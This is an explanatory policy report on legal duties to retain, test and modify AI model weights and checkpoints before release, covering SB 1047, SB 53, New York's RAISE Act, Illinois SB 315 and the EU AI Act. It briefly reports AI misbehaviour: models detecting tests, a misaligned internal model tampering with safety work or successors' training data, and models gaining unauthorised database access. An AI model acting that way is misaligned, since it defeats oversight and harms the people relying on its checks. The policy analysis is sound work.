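# Mandatory Controls on AI Model Weights and Training Checkpoints Before Release

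## Weights, checkpoints and the three kinds of control

An AI model such as the ones behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights, which set how strongly each part of the model's network acts on the next. Training fixes the weights, and together they make the model behave as it does. Anyone with a copy can run or alter the model. Over the past few years, governments in the United States, the European Union and China have adopted or proposed rules that developers must satisfy before releasing a model. Many of these rules concern a company's plans and paperwork. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of nine state, European and voluntary frameworks, found four duties in all of them: to write a safety framework, publish it, assess a model's risks and reduce them. Some rules and proposals go further and would require developers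 to keep, test or change the model's files. What such a duty involves depends on how developers make a model.

### How a model is made and released

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect and clean data. They then pretrain the model by running billions or trillions of examples through it and adjusting the weights whenever it gets something wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. Post-training refines the base model for use. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data, and reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers usually alternate between post-training and testing until they are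 satisfied with the results. They then build the model into a system with an interface, tools and filters, deploy the system, and keep updating it.

Leading companies publish little about how they develop models day by day. The Allen Institute for AI is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives a timetable for a model with 32 billion weights, trained on a cluster of 1,024 chips. About 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the final model. Pretraining and two shorter follow-up stages took about 47 of those days, and post-training took nine. In one of the follow-up stages, the team did two training runs side by side, merged the results and ran evaluations to decide which version to carry forward. In post-training, they ran each stage several times with different settings. A frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its time,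 is far larger, but if its developers work in a similar way, the model under development is at any moment a family of related files, only one or two of which will be released to the public.

The release candidate is the version a developer picks to ship. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes snapshots taken at various points in training and a "helpful-only" version without any safeguards. Testers can use the helpful-only version to see what the model can do when it does not refuse. Unless the card indicates otherwise, its results come from the final snapshots. Because the tested model and the released model can differ, a rule that requires a test has to specify which version must be tested.

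Safeguards against harmful use complicate this further, because developers put some in the weights, by training the model to refuse certain requests, and run others outside the model, as filters and monitoring. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights. Fable is on general release, with extra safeguards that block risky tasks in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos relaxes some of those safeguards for vetted customers. With the earlier Fable 5, Anthropic had a less capable model answer queries on some sensitive topics, which happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. A regulator who examined only the weights of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 would miss the difference in what their customers can do.

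Release is often gradual and begins with use inside the company. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, quote Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". They worry in particular about models that help with AI research, because a compromised or misaligned one could tamper with safety work or with its successors' training data. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes internal use as "upstream" of public release for much the same reason, and adds that some systems in use escape any duty because the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is blurred. So a control that takes effect at public release may apply to a model that has already been in use for some time.

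From there a developer can stop short of the public altogether. Anthropic decided against general availability for Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity. The more common choice is a hosted release, in which users reach the model through the developer's servers and the weights stay private. In an open-weight release the developer publishes the weights for download. The two can follow one another. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe how the model GLM-5.3 went first to vetted security partners in controlled settings, then to a wider group through hosted access, and only after safety evaluations to full publication. (The framework is a joint product of Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese company that makes the GLM models, so the example comes from an interested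 party.)

### What a stored file lets its holder do

The final weights are enough to run the model and fine-tune it, but not to continue the original training from where it stopped.

Large training runs fail often enough that developers save their progress at intervals. Each saved copy of the weights at one moment in training is a checkpoint. If a machine fails, its replacement loads the last checkpoint and training continues from there, as *All is Not Lost* (2025), a paper on recovering from such failures, explains. The weights alone are not enough to restart properly. The optimiser is the procedure that adjusts the weights, and for most large models it also keeps a running record of how each weight has been moving. The popular optimiser Adam keeps two such numbers per weight, so a model with *N* weights needs about 3*N* numbers on disk. According to *DataStates-LLM* (2026), these optimiser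 values make up most of a checkpoint's size, and training cannot successfully restart without them. *Goku* (2025), a paper on a family of video-generating models, reports that its developers also save the state of the random number generators. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) adds the run's position in the data. Together, these make up the training state, which is everything needed to resume or rerun training from a checkpoint.

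*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) resumed training from a downloaded copy of the last pretraining checkpoint and optimiser state of a small OLMo 2 model, an earlier release from the Allen Institute. The study ran the next stage with the institute's published settings and the same data in the same order, except at chosen positions, where it substituted its own passages. An outsider who has the training state, code and data can rerun part of a model's history and change one thing in it, which is impossible with the final weights alone.

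If a late stage of training turns out to have used bad data, a developer with a series of checkpoints can also return to the one before it and train again from there. A series also lets the holder compare versions, which matters for any rule about testing. *How2Everything* (2026) scored successive checkpoints of the same small OLMo 2 model on a test of practical how-to instructions. The model scored 0.06 early in pretraining and 1.59 at the end of it, on the checkpoint that the other researchers had downloaded. It scored 6.39 after the next stage and 5.96 after post-training. A tester who looked only at the end of pretraining would have seen about a quarter of the score that the model reached one stage later. The scores are low and the model is tiny, so the size of the jump will not carry over to frontier systems, but ability does change between versions. Some developers make these changes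 easy to study. According to *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the team behind this open Swiss model published the checkpoint from each stage of post-training separately so that outsiders can trace how the final model was made.

### Retain, test, modify

Legal rules can attach three kinds of duty to the stored products of training, called artefacts here. Under a duty to retain, the developer must keep an artefact in usable form for a set time. Such duties already exist for documents. CSIS found that developers must generally keep their compliance records for the life of the model plus five years, and that the EU AI Act requires ten. The same rule would be much more burdensome for checkpoints, because the developer would also have to keep the training state, which would add storage costs and give thieves one more thing to steal.

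A duty to test requires the developer, before release, to measure what a model can do or let someone else measure it. The EU AI Act imposes such a duty on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, though they may do the testing in-house.

The duty to modify is the most intrusive of the three, since the developer must change the model or its training before the public gets it. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues recommend filtering hazardous material out of the training data and using a kind of fine-tuning that makes safeguards harder to remove. A legislature could make these recommendations compulsory. Filtering works because the model never learns the dangerous material, so a developer ordered to filter when the release candidate is ready would have to start training again.

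Some of these duties require a company to take a safety measure, while others only require it to disclose whether it did. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, requires companies to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, so a company that used none can comply by reporting that. Illinois's SB 315 requires the outside evaluation itself.

The other distinction is between a duty to test and a power to block. A developer may have to test a model and hand over the results without anyone having the authority to stop the release, however alarming the results are. Reporting duties can work the same way. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers register frontier models with the government before deployment, but expressly rejects licensing, which would require official approval before release. The scheme would be enforced through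 fines set as a share of turnover and a requirement that businesses check a model is registered before they use it. Officials could not refuse to register a model because of its test results. A government can also have the power to block a model without imposing a duty to test it. According to CSIS, the executive order that the White House issued in June 2026 created only a voluntary arrangement for early government access to models, yet on June 12 the government used export controls to cut off non-US citizens from Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

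### Why before release, and why after

The most familiar reason for acting early is that nobody can recall published weights. Hosting sites can take a model down, which stops casual users, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that determined people can still find copies elsewhere. Tse and colleagues also cite evidence that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) concludes that irreversibility makes everything a developer does before an open release more important. This is a strong argument for acting early on open-weight models. Unless someone steals the weights, the argument is much weaker for hosted models, because the developer can patch the model, tighten the filters or switch it off.

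Developers also know more about their models than governments do. McKernon and colleagues wrote in 2024 that governments had to rely on whatever developers volunteered, and in 2026 Charnock and colleagues made a similar complaint about internal models. By itself, this gap supports disclosure, but it supports compulsory testing only if developers do not know what the tests would show or would not report it candidly.

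Evidence can also disappear. *Reversible Foundations* (2026), which describes an openly released model with 120 billion weights, separates the published weights and code from a third layer of saved logs, checkpoints and session records. Only the third layer shows in full detail how the team produced the released files. A company that deletes these records cannot recreate them later for an investigator, so a duty to keep them has to start during training. This argument supports requiring companies to keep records, but not blocking a release.

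Finally, the harm may be larger than the company can pay for. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, and the threat of a lawsuit gives it less reason to be careful. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) considers, among other questions, whether frontier AI companies are in that position. As a rough guide to scale, SB 53 applies its main duties to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue, and current state bills set the financial threshold for a catastrophe above $1 billion in damage. A single qualifying event could therefore cost the smallest covered company two years' revenue. The largest companies could absorb that loss, but not necessarily the kind of disaster that motivates the laws. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) summarises an older argument for regulating in advance, made by legal scholars such as Matthew Scherer and Margot Kaminski, that regulation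 can prevent a harm while a lawsuit can at best compensate for it.

People who prefer to act after a model's release argue that its behaviour is hard to predict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before deployment do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world, and reports that models have become better at telling a test from real use. It also warns that rules made too early may be useless or harmful, but admits that waiting for proof leaves people exposed. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) concludes that law should give more attention to what happens after harm has occurred. Incident reports are the quickest tool for this. The California and Illinois laws typically give a developer 15 days to report a serious incident, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. Published disclosures also help, because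 outsiders can check a company's later conduct against them.

Liability has the longest history, but it has weaknesses. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) favours a larger role for liability but acknowledges that it cannot prevent every harm and needs to be combined with regulation. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts liability for the ways people use AI but argues that it is ill-suited to frontier development, partly because judges and juries without special expertise would end up setting the first standards. A claimant also has to show what went wrong inside a company that holds nearly all the evidence. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* describes reforms that shift some of that burden by presuming a defect unless the developer can rebut it. The developer would then want its checkpoints and logs as evidence as much as the claimant does.

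## California's SB 1047 and the state laws that followed it

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their models and keep records of the tests, and barred them from releasing any model that posed too great a risk. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that keep many of the bill's provisions but omit the strictest.

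Senator Scott Wiener's bill changed several times in the legislature, and some of the best-known complaints about it apply only to earlier drafts. The final text is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). Its requirements would have applied to a developer in roughly the following order.

### Which models counted

SB 1047 defined a "covered model" as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations that, by the developer's estimate, cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices when training began. The bill therefore targeted models that did not exist yet. The most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of that computation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of a June draft.

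Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new covered model. Anyone who fell below either threshold had no duties under the bill, and the original developer remained responsible for the fine-tuned version, which the bill classed as a "covered model derivative."

SB 1047's definition of a derivative covers unmodified copies, copies combined with other software, and copies fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations. Read literally, though, it covers the fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. A copy fine-tuned for $50,000 to remove the model's refusals would fall outside the definition, although cheap modifications of this kind were a large part of the worry. This looks like a drafting slip. The June draft had no such cost condition, and the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section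 Summary*, an explainer that defends the bill, describes a derivative simply as a copy or modified version of a covered model.

From 2027 a state agency would have updated the computation thresholds every year, but only the legislature could change the dollar amounts, apart from inflation adjustments. The committee was concerned that falling computing prices could leave capable models outside the bill. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and the price of computing then halved, a developer could train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations for $75 million and have no obligations under the bill, however capable the model was.

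### Before training

SB 1047 would have required developers to put most safety measures in place before training began. These included protecting the model against theft, misuse and unsafe modification, even by attackers with the skill and resources of a foreign intelligence service.

The bill also required the developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" promptly, stopping the training run, the model and every derivative that the developer controlled. Before doing so, the developer had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, such as a hospital or power company that had come to depend on the model. Companies that ran large computing clusters had to be able to cut off customers who were using them to train or run models covered by the bill. The developer set the conditions for a shutdown and had to put them in writing. No agency could order one, although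 the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction.

A developer that had shut a model down could still keep the weights and restart it later. The June draft would have let the Attorney General seek deletion of a model and its weights. The final text does not mention deletion, although it lets courts grant any other relief they consider appropriate.

The last major item was a written safety and security protocol, which had to set out how the developer would test whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from crimes a model committed with little human oversight; and other harms of similar gravity. It excluded harm from information that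 an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. The protocol also had to explain how the tests dealt with later modification, including fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. This requirement partly made up for the gap in the definition of a derivative. The developer had to write the protocol in enough detail for an outsider to check whether staff had followed it, publish a redacted copy and show the full version to the Attorney General on request.

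The bill required developers to take reasonable care in choosing their own methods, and it did not name any tests or pass marks.

### Before release

The next group of duties would have applied before the developer released a model to the public or used it for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. An engineer who used an unreleased model to write ordinary company software would have triggered them. The bill therefore covered internal use before release, which rules tied to public release do not cover.

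At that point the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It also had to take reasonable care to put safeguards in place and to ensure that investigators could trace a model's actions back to it. The bill prohibited use or release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

The developer would have made this decision itself. Its chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would have had to send the Attorney General a signed statement of compliance within 30 days after first use or release, so the state would have learned of the assessment when the model was already out. From January 2026, an independent auditor would have checked compliance every year. If a case reached court, the judge would have considered how good the protocol was, whether the company had followed it, and how it compared with the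 protocols of developers of similarly powerful models.

SB 1047 would not have required government approval to release a model, so the people who called it a licensing system were wrong. But it went well beyond disclosure, because a developer that tested its model honestly, found an unreasonable risk and published the result would still have broken the law by releasing the model.

### Records, but not weights

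The developer had to keep the full protocol, with dated revisions, for as long as the model was publicly available plus five years. The same period applied to audit reports and to information on the specific tests and their results, which had to include "sufficient detail for third parties to replicate the testing procedure".

The bill did not require developers to keep the weights of the released version or of any checkpoint, which limits what an investigator could prove from the test records. If a company updated a hosted model every few months and a serious incident happened two years after launch, an investigator could obtain the original test questions, settings and scores, but could repeat the tests only on whatever version still existed. A different score would not show whether the first assessment had been careless. Companies may well keep old weights for their own reasons.

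### The penalty for a $200 million training run

For a first violation, the bill capped the civil penalty at 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, not counting salaries or data. The cap rose to 30 percent for each later violation. If the computing cost $200 million, the maximum penalty would have been $20 million for the first violation and $60 million for each later one.

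These penalties were available only if a violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. A company that never wrote a protocol risked an injunction but no percentage fine if its violation caused no such harm or threat. After a disaster, the penalty would also have been small compared with the damages the Attorney General could have claimed in addition, since $20 million is 4 percent of the $500 million in damage that the definition of critical harm uses as a threshold. The percentage penalty would probably have mattered most for near misses, where there was little damage to claim for.

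### The argument over the bill

The sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. According to the committee's 2024 account, they argued that the potential harm was too large for the state to wait for it to happen, and that the bill applied only to a few companies able to spend $100 million on a single training run. The committee added that leading developers already claimed to do this kind of risk assessment. It also quoted an open letter in which current and former employees of AI companies wrote that their employers had strong financial incentives to avoid oversight. The law would therefore add little burden for companies already doing the assessments, and the public needed it to cover any that were not.

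Developers of open-weight models and their allies objected most to the shutdown duty. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would have to build an off switch into models they intended to give away, and would be held responsible for uses they could not control. The committee's amendments addressed the first objection by limiting the duty to models and derivatives under the developer's control, so developers did not have to be able to shut down copies that others had downloaded.

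That amendment did not help with the release ban. A company that kept its weights private could decide who fine-tuned the model and watch what they did, while a company that published them had to judge once, in advance, whether anything others might plausibly do to the model created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The bill held both to the same standard, which was much harder for the open developer to meet. That seems right for a model that really could help someone kill thousands of people, because nobody can take the weights back. In less clear cases, the difficulty of meeting the standard would have been a strong reason not to publish.

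The committee also doubted that a developer could guarantee safety across the wide range of modifications the draft covered. The original developer was responsible for any version fine-tuned with up to 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the original computation. The committee compared this with leaked and possibly unreliable figures for GPT-4, which put its training data at about 13 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). OpenAI said that a model's behaviour began to change after 50 to 100 fine-tuning examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. On those numbers, someone could noticeably alter a model using about one 65-millionth as much data as its original training. Later evidence on how easily fine-tuning removes safeguards suggests the committee's doubt was well founded.

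The reply was that the bill did not require a guarantee. The June draft required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk, but the final text required "reasonable care" instead. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that ordinary negligence law already applies this standard. A developer had to take sensible precautions against foreseeable modifications, and would not be in breach merely because someone got around them. This answers the claim that compliance was impossible, but not the complaint that nobody could say in advance what reasonable care would involve.

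Trade groups had other complaints. The Chamber of Progress predicted that the bill's treatment of derivative models would entrench the largest developers. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to an early provision that exempted developers from most duties if they certified, before training a model, that it would lack hazardous capabilities. It argued that developers could not know this without training the model. The criticism was fair, and the June amendments removed the provision.

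In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's focus on model size. He wrote that regulating only the most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous or more so. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to even basic functions if a large system performed them.

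Newsom's point about small models is valid. Computation is a rough guide to danger, and the committee had also noted that a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of critical harm while one trained with 10^26 might be harmless. But taken alone, this is a reason to cover more models, and the veto left small and large ones equally unregulated. His point about settings fits a different kind of law. Whether a hospital uses a model to choose treatments matters a great deal, but a model that can help design a pathogen is dangerous wherever its user is. In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe and accepted that the state might have to act alone, provided that it relied on empirical evidence.

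In a press release from Senator Wiener's office, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a co-sponsor of the bill, called the veto a gamble with public safety because catastrophic threats might develop quickly.

### What survived in three states

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener turned the recommendations into a second bill, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing the first.

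The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps SB 1047's threshold of 10^26 operations but drops its $100 million training cost requirement. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they test for catastrophic risk, reduce it, secure unreleased weights and decide whether to deploy a model. By the time they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use, normally every three months.

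The law's rule for derivative models is simpler than SB 1047's. A developer must publish a new report when it releases a "substantially modified" version of its own model, and its framework must explain how it decides which modifications are substantial. The law does not explicitly make the developer responsible for what others do with published weights.

The shutdown duty was dropped in stages. A July draft of SB 53, analyzed in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), would have required developers only to disclose whether they could shut a model down. The enacted law does not require even that disclosure. It also omits the draft's requirement that developers explain why they released a model despite a catastrophic risk, the annual audits the committee wanted from 2030, and the ban on releasing models at unreasonable risk. A company can lawfully release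 a model after reporting alarming results, provided that its own framework allows it.

New York followed a similar path in less time. The original Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025, required safety protocols before release and annual reviews. According to IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, it also allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's percentages would have produced the same amounts for a $100 million training run. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after negotiating changes with the legislature. The amendment was signed on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

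The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, replaced the 2025 version with a new article. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, the new article's requirements for frameworks and transparency reports are identical to California's. But New York added an oversight office with rulemaking power within its Department of Financial Services, and it requires developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days.

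New York also has a requirement that resembles a licence. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (Public.Law), no large frontier developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. This condition applies to training as well as release, but it is closer to company registration than product approval because the statement covers who the developer is, not what its model can do.

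On 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, making Illinois the third state to regulate large AI developers in this way and the first to require them to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move from transparency to verification. The engrossed bill, an earlier version of the text, sets out how the audits would work.

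From January 2028, the auditor checks whether the developer has followed its framework and met its publication duties. Neither party may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor may see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies or notes. The developer keeps the full report while the model is deployed and for five years afterwards.

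The audit examines a company's conduct. An auditor could confirm that a developer ran every test it had promised without testing the model. The engrossed bill does not make clear whether "materials" includes the weights. A clean audit would show only that the developer did what its framework promised, which may be little.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
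|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Never | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ability to shut down | Required | No duty | No duty | No duty |
| Ban on release at unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |
| Annual outside audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Duty to keep weights | No | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of training compute cost | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

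For the $200 million training run, SB 53's maximum fine is one twentieth of what SB 1047 would have allowed for a first violation. But it applies more readily, because the Attorney General can seek it for a missing report or a broken commitment without showing that anyone was harmed. CSIS notes that bills in Michigan and Massachusetts also centre on published safety frameworks.

### Disclosure instead of prescription

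Dean Ball, who wrote *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, has drafted a federal statute along the same lines, under which developers would publish their safety plans and federal law would override some state rules. The case for this approach is that researchers do not yet know which tests predict harm, so a law that prescribes a specific test may prescribe the wrong one. Companies would then spend their effort on that test until the legislature changed the law. Because companies have most of the relevant expertise, the law can instead let them choose their methods, require them to publish those methods, and hold them to what they published. Officials and outside researchers can then compare companies' methods, and the comparison can inform later rules.

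Disclosure also places little burden on developers. In SB 53, the legislature found that the major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but that some reported too little or too inconsistently. Most of the burden therefore falls on those whose reporting fell short. The law also makes it harder for a company to weaken its commitments quietly, because the company must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

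Some of SB 1047's supporters valued it for similar reasons. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047*, a long defence of the bill, presents transparency as the main thing it would have added to existing law. If that is right, SB 53 kept more of the bill's substance than the list of deletions suggests. But it lost one important kind of transparency, because SB 1047 would have required test records that others could use to repeat the tests, and SB 53 requires only summaries.

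Disclosure helps only if someone can check the information and act on it in time. SB 53 lets a developer publish its risk summary at the moment of release. This may be good enough for a hosted model, but if the weights are open, people could download the model while critics were still reading the risk assessment.

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) points out that the law also provides no systematic way to verify compliance, which leaves enforcement to press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. It quotes Newsom's own verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough". The group is an advocacy organisation with a stake in stronger rules, but the text of the statute supports its criticism. SB 53 protects whistleblowers and punishes false statements, but it gives no official or auditor the right to inspect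 a model or see the full test results.

The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), by Scott Singer and 12 co-authors, is more favourable. It presents SB 53 as a way to gather evidence while policymakers are still unsure what to require, and as a first step that should not be the last. It credits the law with inspiring the New York and Illinois frameworks, and argues that some risks that were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have since been documented, such as models exploiting unknown software flaws and gaining unauthorised access to outside databases. Co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the working group that recommended "trust but verify" and now works at Anthropic. Ball, who was on the report's advisory group, is now at OpenAI.

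The Carnegie report is a guide to implementing SB 53, which had been in force for about ten months, and does not measure whether the law has made any model safer. According to the report, how much the law achieves will depend on which companies it covers, how much detail a framework must contain and how officials sort through incident reports. The report also calls for fuller reporting of serious incidents, preparation for AI systems that can automate AI research, and a larger supply of people able to evaluate models. Illinois will be an early test of that supply, because developers there must start hiring auditors in January 2028. The California committee that proposed audits in 2025 wanted to wait until 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow.

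## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further than the American state laws. A company that offers one of the most advanced models in Europe must test it and reduce the risks it finds. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has had the power to examine such a model, including its weights, and to demand its withdrawal. Companies still do not need official approval before a launch.

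The Act briefly lists four duties for the provider of a model with "systemic risk", roughly the potential for harm on a European scale (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a law firm's marked-up copy of the text). The provider, meaning whoever puts the model on the market under its own name, must evaluate the model, partly by attacking it on purpose to find weaknesses. It must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

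Most of the detail comes from the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted. The Code is voluntary. Providers that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the Act, while others must satisfy the Commission by other adequate means.

### Which models, and from when

The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these rules, treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce language, or images or video from text, according to the law firm Steptoe. Above 10^25 operations, the Act presumes systemic risk. Newsom's complaint about SB 1047, that a size threshold misses dangerous small models, applies less to the Act because the Commission can designate a smaller model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities. The provider of a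 model above the threshold can argue that the presumption should not apply to it, and the Commission decides.

The duties apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, whether or not it charges for the model and wherever it is based. The Act excludes research, testing and development before that point, but it also requires providers to assess risks that stem from a model's development. It does not explain how these two provisions fit together. They are consistent if the exclusion covers models that never reach the market, while a provider that does launch a model must be able to show that it assessed those risks beforehand.

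Internal use can count as placing a model on the market. The European Commission's Q&A *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that this happens when a provider builds the model into its own AI system and puts that system into service. An exemption for purely internal processes does not cover models with systemic risk, so a company whose staff in Paris work with an unreleased frontier model may already have the full set of duties. The Act's definition of putting a system into service covers a company's own use only "in the Union", so staff in San Francisco doing the same work probably fall outside it, which is a large gap because most of the leading developers are American.

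### One model from mid-training to launch

Suppose a Californian company plans a model called Larch. Pretraining will use 8 × 10^25 operations and run from 1 February to 30 April 2027, and the company wants to launch in Europe on 1 September.

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computation in advance, so the company knows from its training plan whether the model will cross the threshold. If it settles on a plan that exceeds the threshold on 1 February, it must notify the Commission by 15 February.

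Under the Code, the company then has four weeks, until 15 March, to finalise a safety and security framework, and must in any case do so at least two weeks before launch. The framework describes how the company will find, measure and reduce serious risks. It sorts them into tiers, usually by what the model can do, and states which safeguards each tier requires, when the company expects to reach the next tier, and who is responsible. The company must send the AI Office the unredacted text within five business days of finalising it.

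The company also has to name "trigger points" in its framework, at which it runs lighter tests, such as automated ones. It can define them by time, training computation, stage of development or the number of people with access. Larch sets one at every doubling of computation from 10^25 operations and another after each stage of post-training. In mid-March, the checkpoint at 4 × 10^25 operations does far better than expected on questions about laboratory work with pathogens. Larch now has to widen its tests or bring forward the full assessment, and it may need to start protecting the weights better that day. The trigger points during post-training matter too, because abilities can jump after pretraining, as they did in the small OLMo 2 model.

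The Act and the Code come closer than any of the American laws to a legal duty to evaluate models during training, but the duty is indirect. The Act requires evaluation without setting a timetable, and the Commission can fine a company for breaking the Act but not the Code. A company that has not signed the Code could argue that testing only the finished model meets its duty, although that is hard to reconcile with the Act's reference to risks from development. Signatories also have discretion because they choose their own trigger points, but they must justify their choices in their frameworks, and the AI Office can challenge them.

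Before launch the company carries out a full assessment. The Code names four risks that every signatory must consider:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- attacks on computer systems
- harmful manipulation of people

For each risk, the company gathers evidence, tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art, works out how harm could occur, and estimates how likely and severe it would be. It compares the result with its own criteria, leaving a safety margin. If the risk is too high, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment.

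A signatory also commits not to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model unless it has judged the model's risks acceptable. This commitment resembles SB 1047's ban on release at unreasonable risk, but is broader in one way because it also covers development. The important difference is that the company sets the standard, whereas a California court could have decided what was unreasonable under SB 1047. Suppose that in June, a version of Larch without refusals exceeds the company's own limit for biological risk. The company adds a filter on biology questions, restricts some features to vetted customers and repeats the assessment, then accepts the remaining risk in August.

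The Act accepts in-house testing, but the Code also requires independent outside evaluators, unless the company searched early and could not find qualified ones, or the model counts as similarly safe to an earlier one. The evaluators need enough time, information and access, normally including access to a version with reduced safeguards. After launch, the company must give outside evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to its counterpart with the fewest safeguards. It can provide this access through its servers, on its premises or on hardware it supplies.

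The company then writes a model report, in which it describes the model, the tests and the safeguards, attaches the outside evaluators' reports, and explains why it thinks the remaining risk is acceptable and what would change that judgment. Because the company is based outside the EU, it must also appoint a representative there, who checks that the documentation exists.

The Code requires the company to protect a model's weights throughout the model's lifecycle and to set a security goal that covers at least insiders and outside non-state attackers, including criminals. That is less demanding than SB 1047, which named attackers with the resources of a foreign intelligence service. A model is exempt if it is less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download.

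On 1 September the company launches Larch and gives the AI Office the unredacted report. The company does not have to wait for a reply. If the AI Office considers the company to be acting in good faith, the company can send a short interim report and deliver the full one as late as 22 September, 15 business days after launch, when customers have been using Larch for three weeks.

### What the company keeps

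The Act and the Code require a thorough written record of Larch, but they do not require the company to keep Larch itself.

| Item | Duty |
|---|---|
| Descriptions of the design, tests, results and safeguards | Keep for ten years after launch |
| Records of serious incidents | Keep for at least five years |
| Random samples of the model's answers in tests | Include in the model report |
| Training data | Describe it and publish a summary |
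| Final weights | Protect them; no duty to keep them |
| Checkpoints and optimiser values | Describe the training process; no duty to keep them |

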